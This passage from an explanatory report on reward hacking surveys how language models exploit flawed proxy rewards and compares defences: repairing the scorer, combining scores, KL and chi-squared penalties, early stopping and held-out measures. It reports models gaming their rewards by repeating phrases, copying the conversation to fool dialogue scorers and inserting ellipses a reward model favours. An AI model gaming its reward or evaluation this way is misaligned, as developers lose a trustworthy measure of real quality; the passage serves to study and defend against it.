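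Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to write stories, with a language model as the judge. When the judge used a fixed list of criteria, the model's score for repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58, and some stories contained stray non-English tokens. When the team introduced the criteria gradually and had the judge compare pairs of stories, that score fell to 7.52. The figures don't show which change reduced the repetition, and both may have contributed.

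### How much optimisation is safe?

A proxy that would fail under unlimited optimisation can still be useful if training stops early enough. The models in *BLEUBERI*, for example, improved when trained on BLEU, despite the metric's known flaws. Skalse and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

Laidlaw and colleagues give a condition under which training on a proxy is certain to help. If r is the correlation between the proxy and quality on the base model's outputs, then

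**gain in quality ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))**

Both gains are in standard deviations of the base model's scores. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the base model's. It grows quickly when the trained model favours answers that the base model rarely gave.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the trained model always gives one particular answer. If the base model gave that answer half the time, χ² is 1, and the proxy has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations to guarantee a gain in quality. If the base model gave it once in 1,000 times, χ² is 999, and the proxy has to rise by about 19 standard deviations. A rare looping answer could hardly raise the proxy that much. The usual training penalty uses a different measure of drift, the *KL divergence*, which rises only from 0.69 to 6.9 between these two cases, so it restrains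 rare answers less.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the KL and chi-squared penalties on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one standing in for true quality. The base model scored 16.37 on the larger reward model. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These results support limiting optimisation, but the two penalties differ by less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The researchers also report the penalty strength that did best on the larger model, and a developer often has no such measure of true quality to choose by.

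There is no general rule for when to stop optimising a proxy. Motwani and colleagues trained story-writing models on one criterion at a time for 200 steps. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall quality peaked near step 100 and then fell. A developer watching only the training score would have missed the peak. The decline can also be sudden. Pang and colleagues cite experiments in which more capable agents were better at exploiting a flawed reward, so a stopping point that is safe for one model may be too late for a stronger one.

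### Comparing the defences

*Repairing the rule* works best when the flaw is known and easy to define. For example, switching from two-sided checking to one-to-one matching takes almost no effort. But repair doesn't address flaws that no one has noticed. With a learned scorer, repair usually means collecting human ratings of the model's latest outputs and retraining the scorer, which Pang and colleagues consider effective but expensive.

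*Combining scores* helps only if the scores have different flaws. Deriu and colleagues tested USR Full, which combines two other scorers. It seemed fairly robust to the strategies that training found, which scored below human replies on two of the three datasets. But copying the conversation scored above human replies on all three, because copying also scored very well on both components. A more independent check can add more. In the mathematics experiments, a method called PURE scored 76.0% with process rewards alone and 82.4% when the reward also included a check of the final answer.

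Limiting optimisation offers some protection against unknown flaws in the proxy, but it also limits real improvement. When Motwani and colleagues added a KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original model, their method's win rate against that model fell from 73.9% to 50.5%, no better than chance. Such a penalty also does little to prevent repetition if the original model already gives repetitive loops a high probability. In Pang and colleagues' translation experiment, repetition remained a problem even with a strong penalty.

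Checking with a measure not used in training can reveal exploitation, though it doesn't prevent it. In another of Pang and colleagues' experiments, a translation model learned to insert ellipses, which its reward model scored highly. The reward rose, but BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before this training.

The held-out measure mustn't share the proxy's flaw. If a model trained on two-sided checking learns to write "on the mat" five times, pair counting would appear to confirm that the text had improved, because it also counts the repeats as matches. One-to-one F1 or a count of repeated phrases would expose the problem.

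Held-out measures can still disagree with each other. In a study by Motwani and colleagues, professional annotators preferred stories from after training to stories from before it 70.5% of the time. One of the three outside model judges also preferred the later stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but when it rated stories against a list of criteria, it gave the later ones a slightly lower average score, 40.0 compared with 40.8 for the earlier ones.

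Researchers who use a held-out measure to choose among many training runs are optimising that measure too, which makes it less independent. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even the larger reward model they used as the standard of quality could be hacked with enough optimisation.
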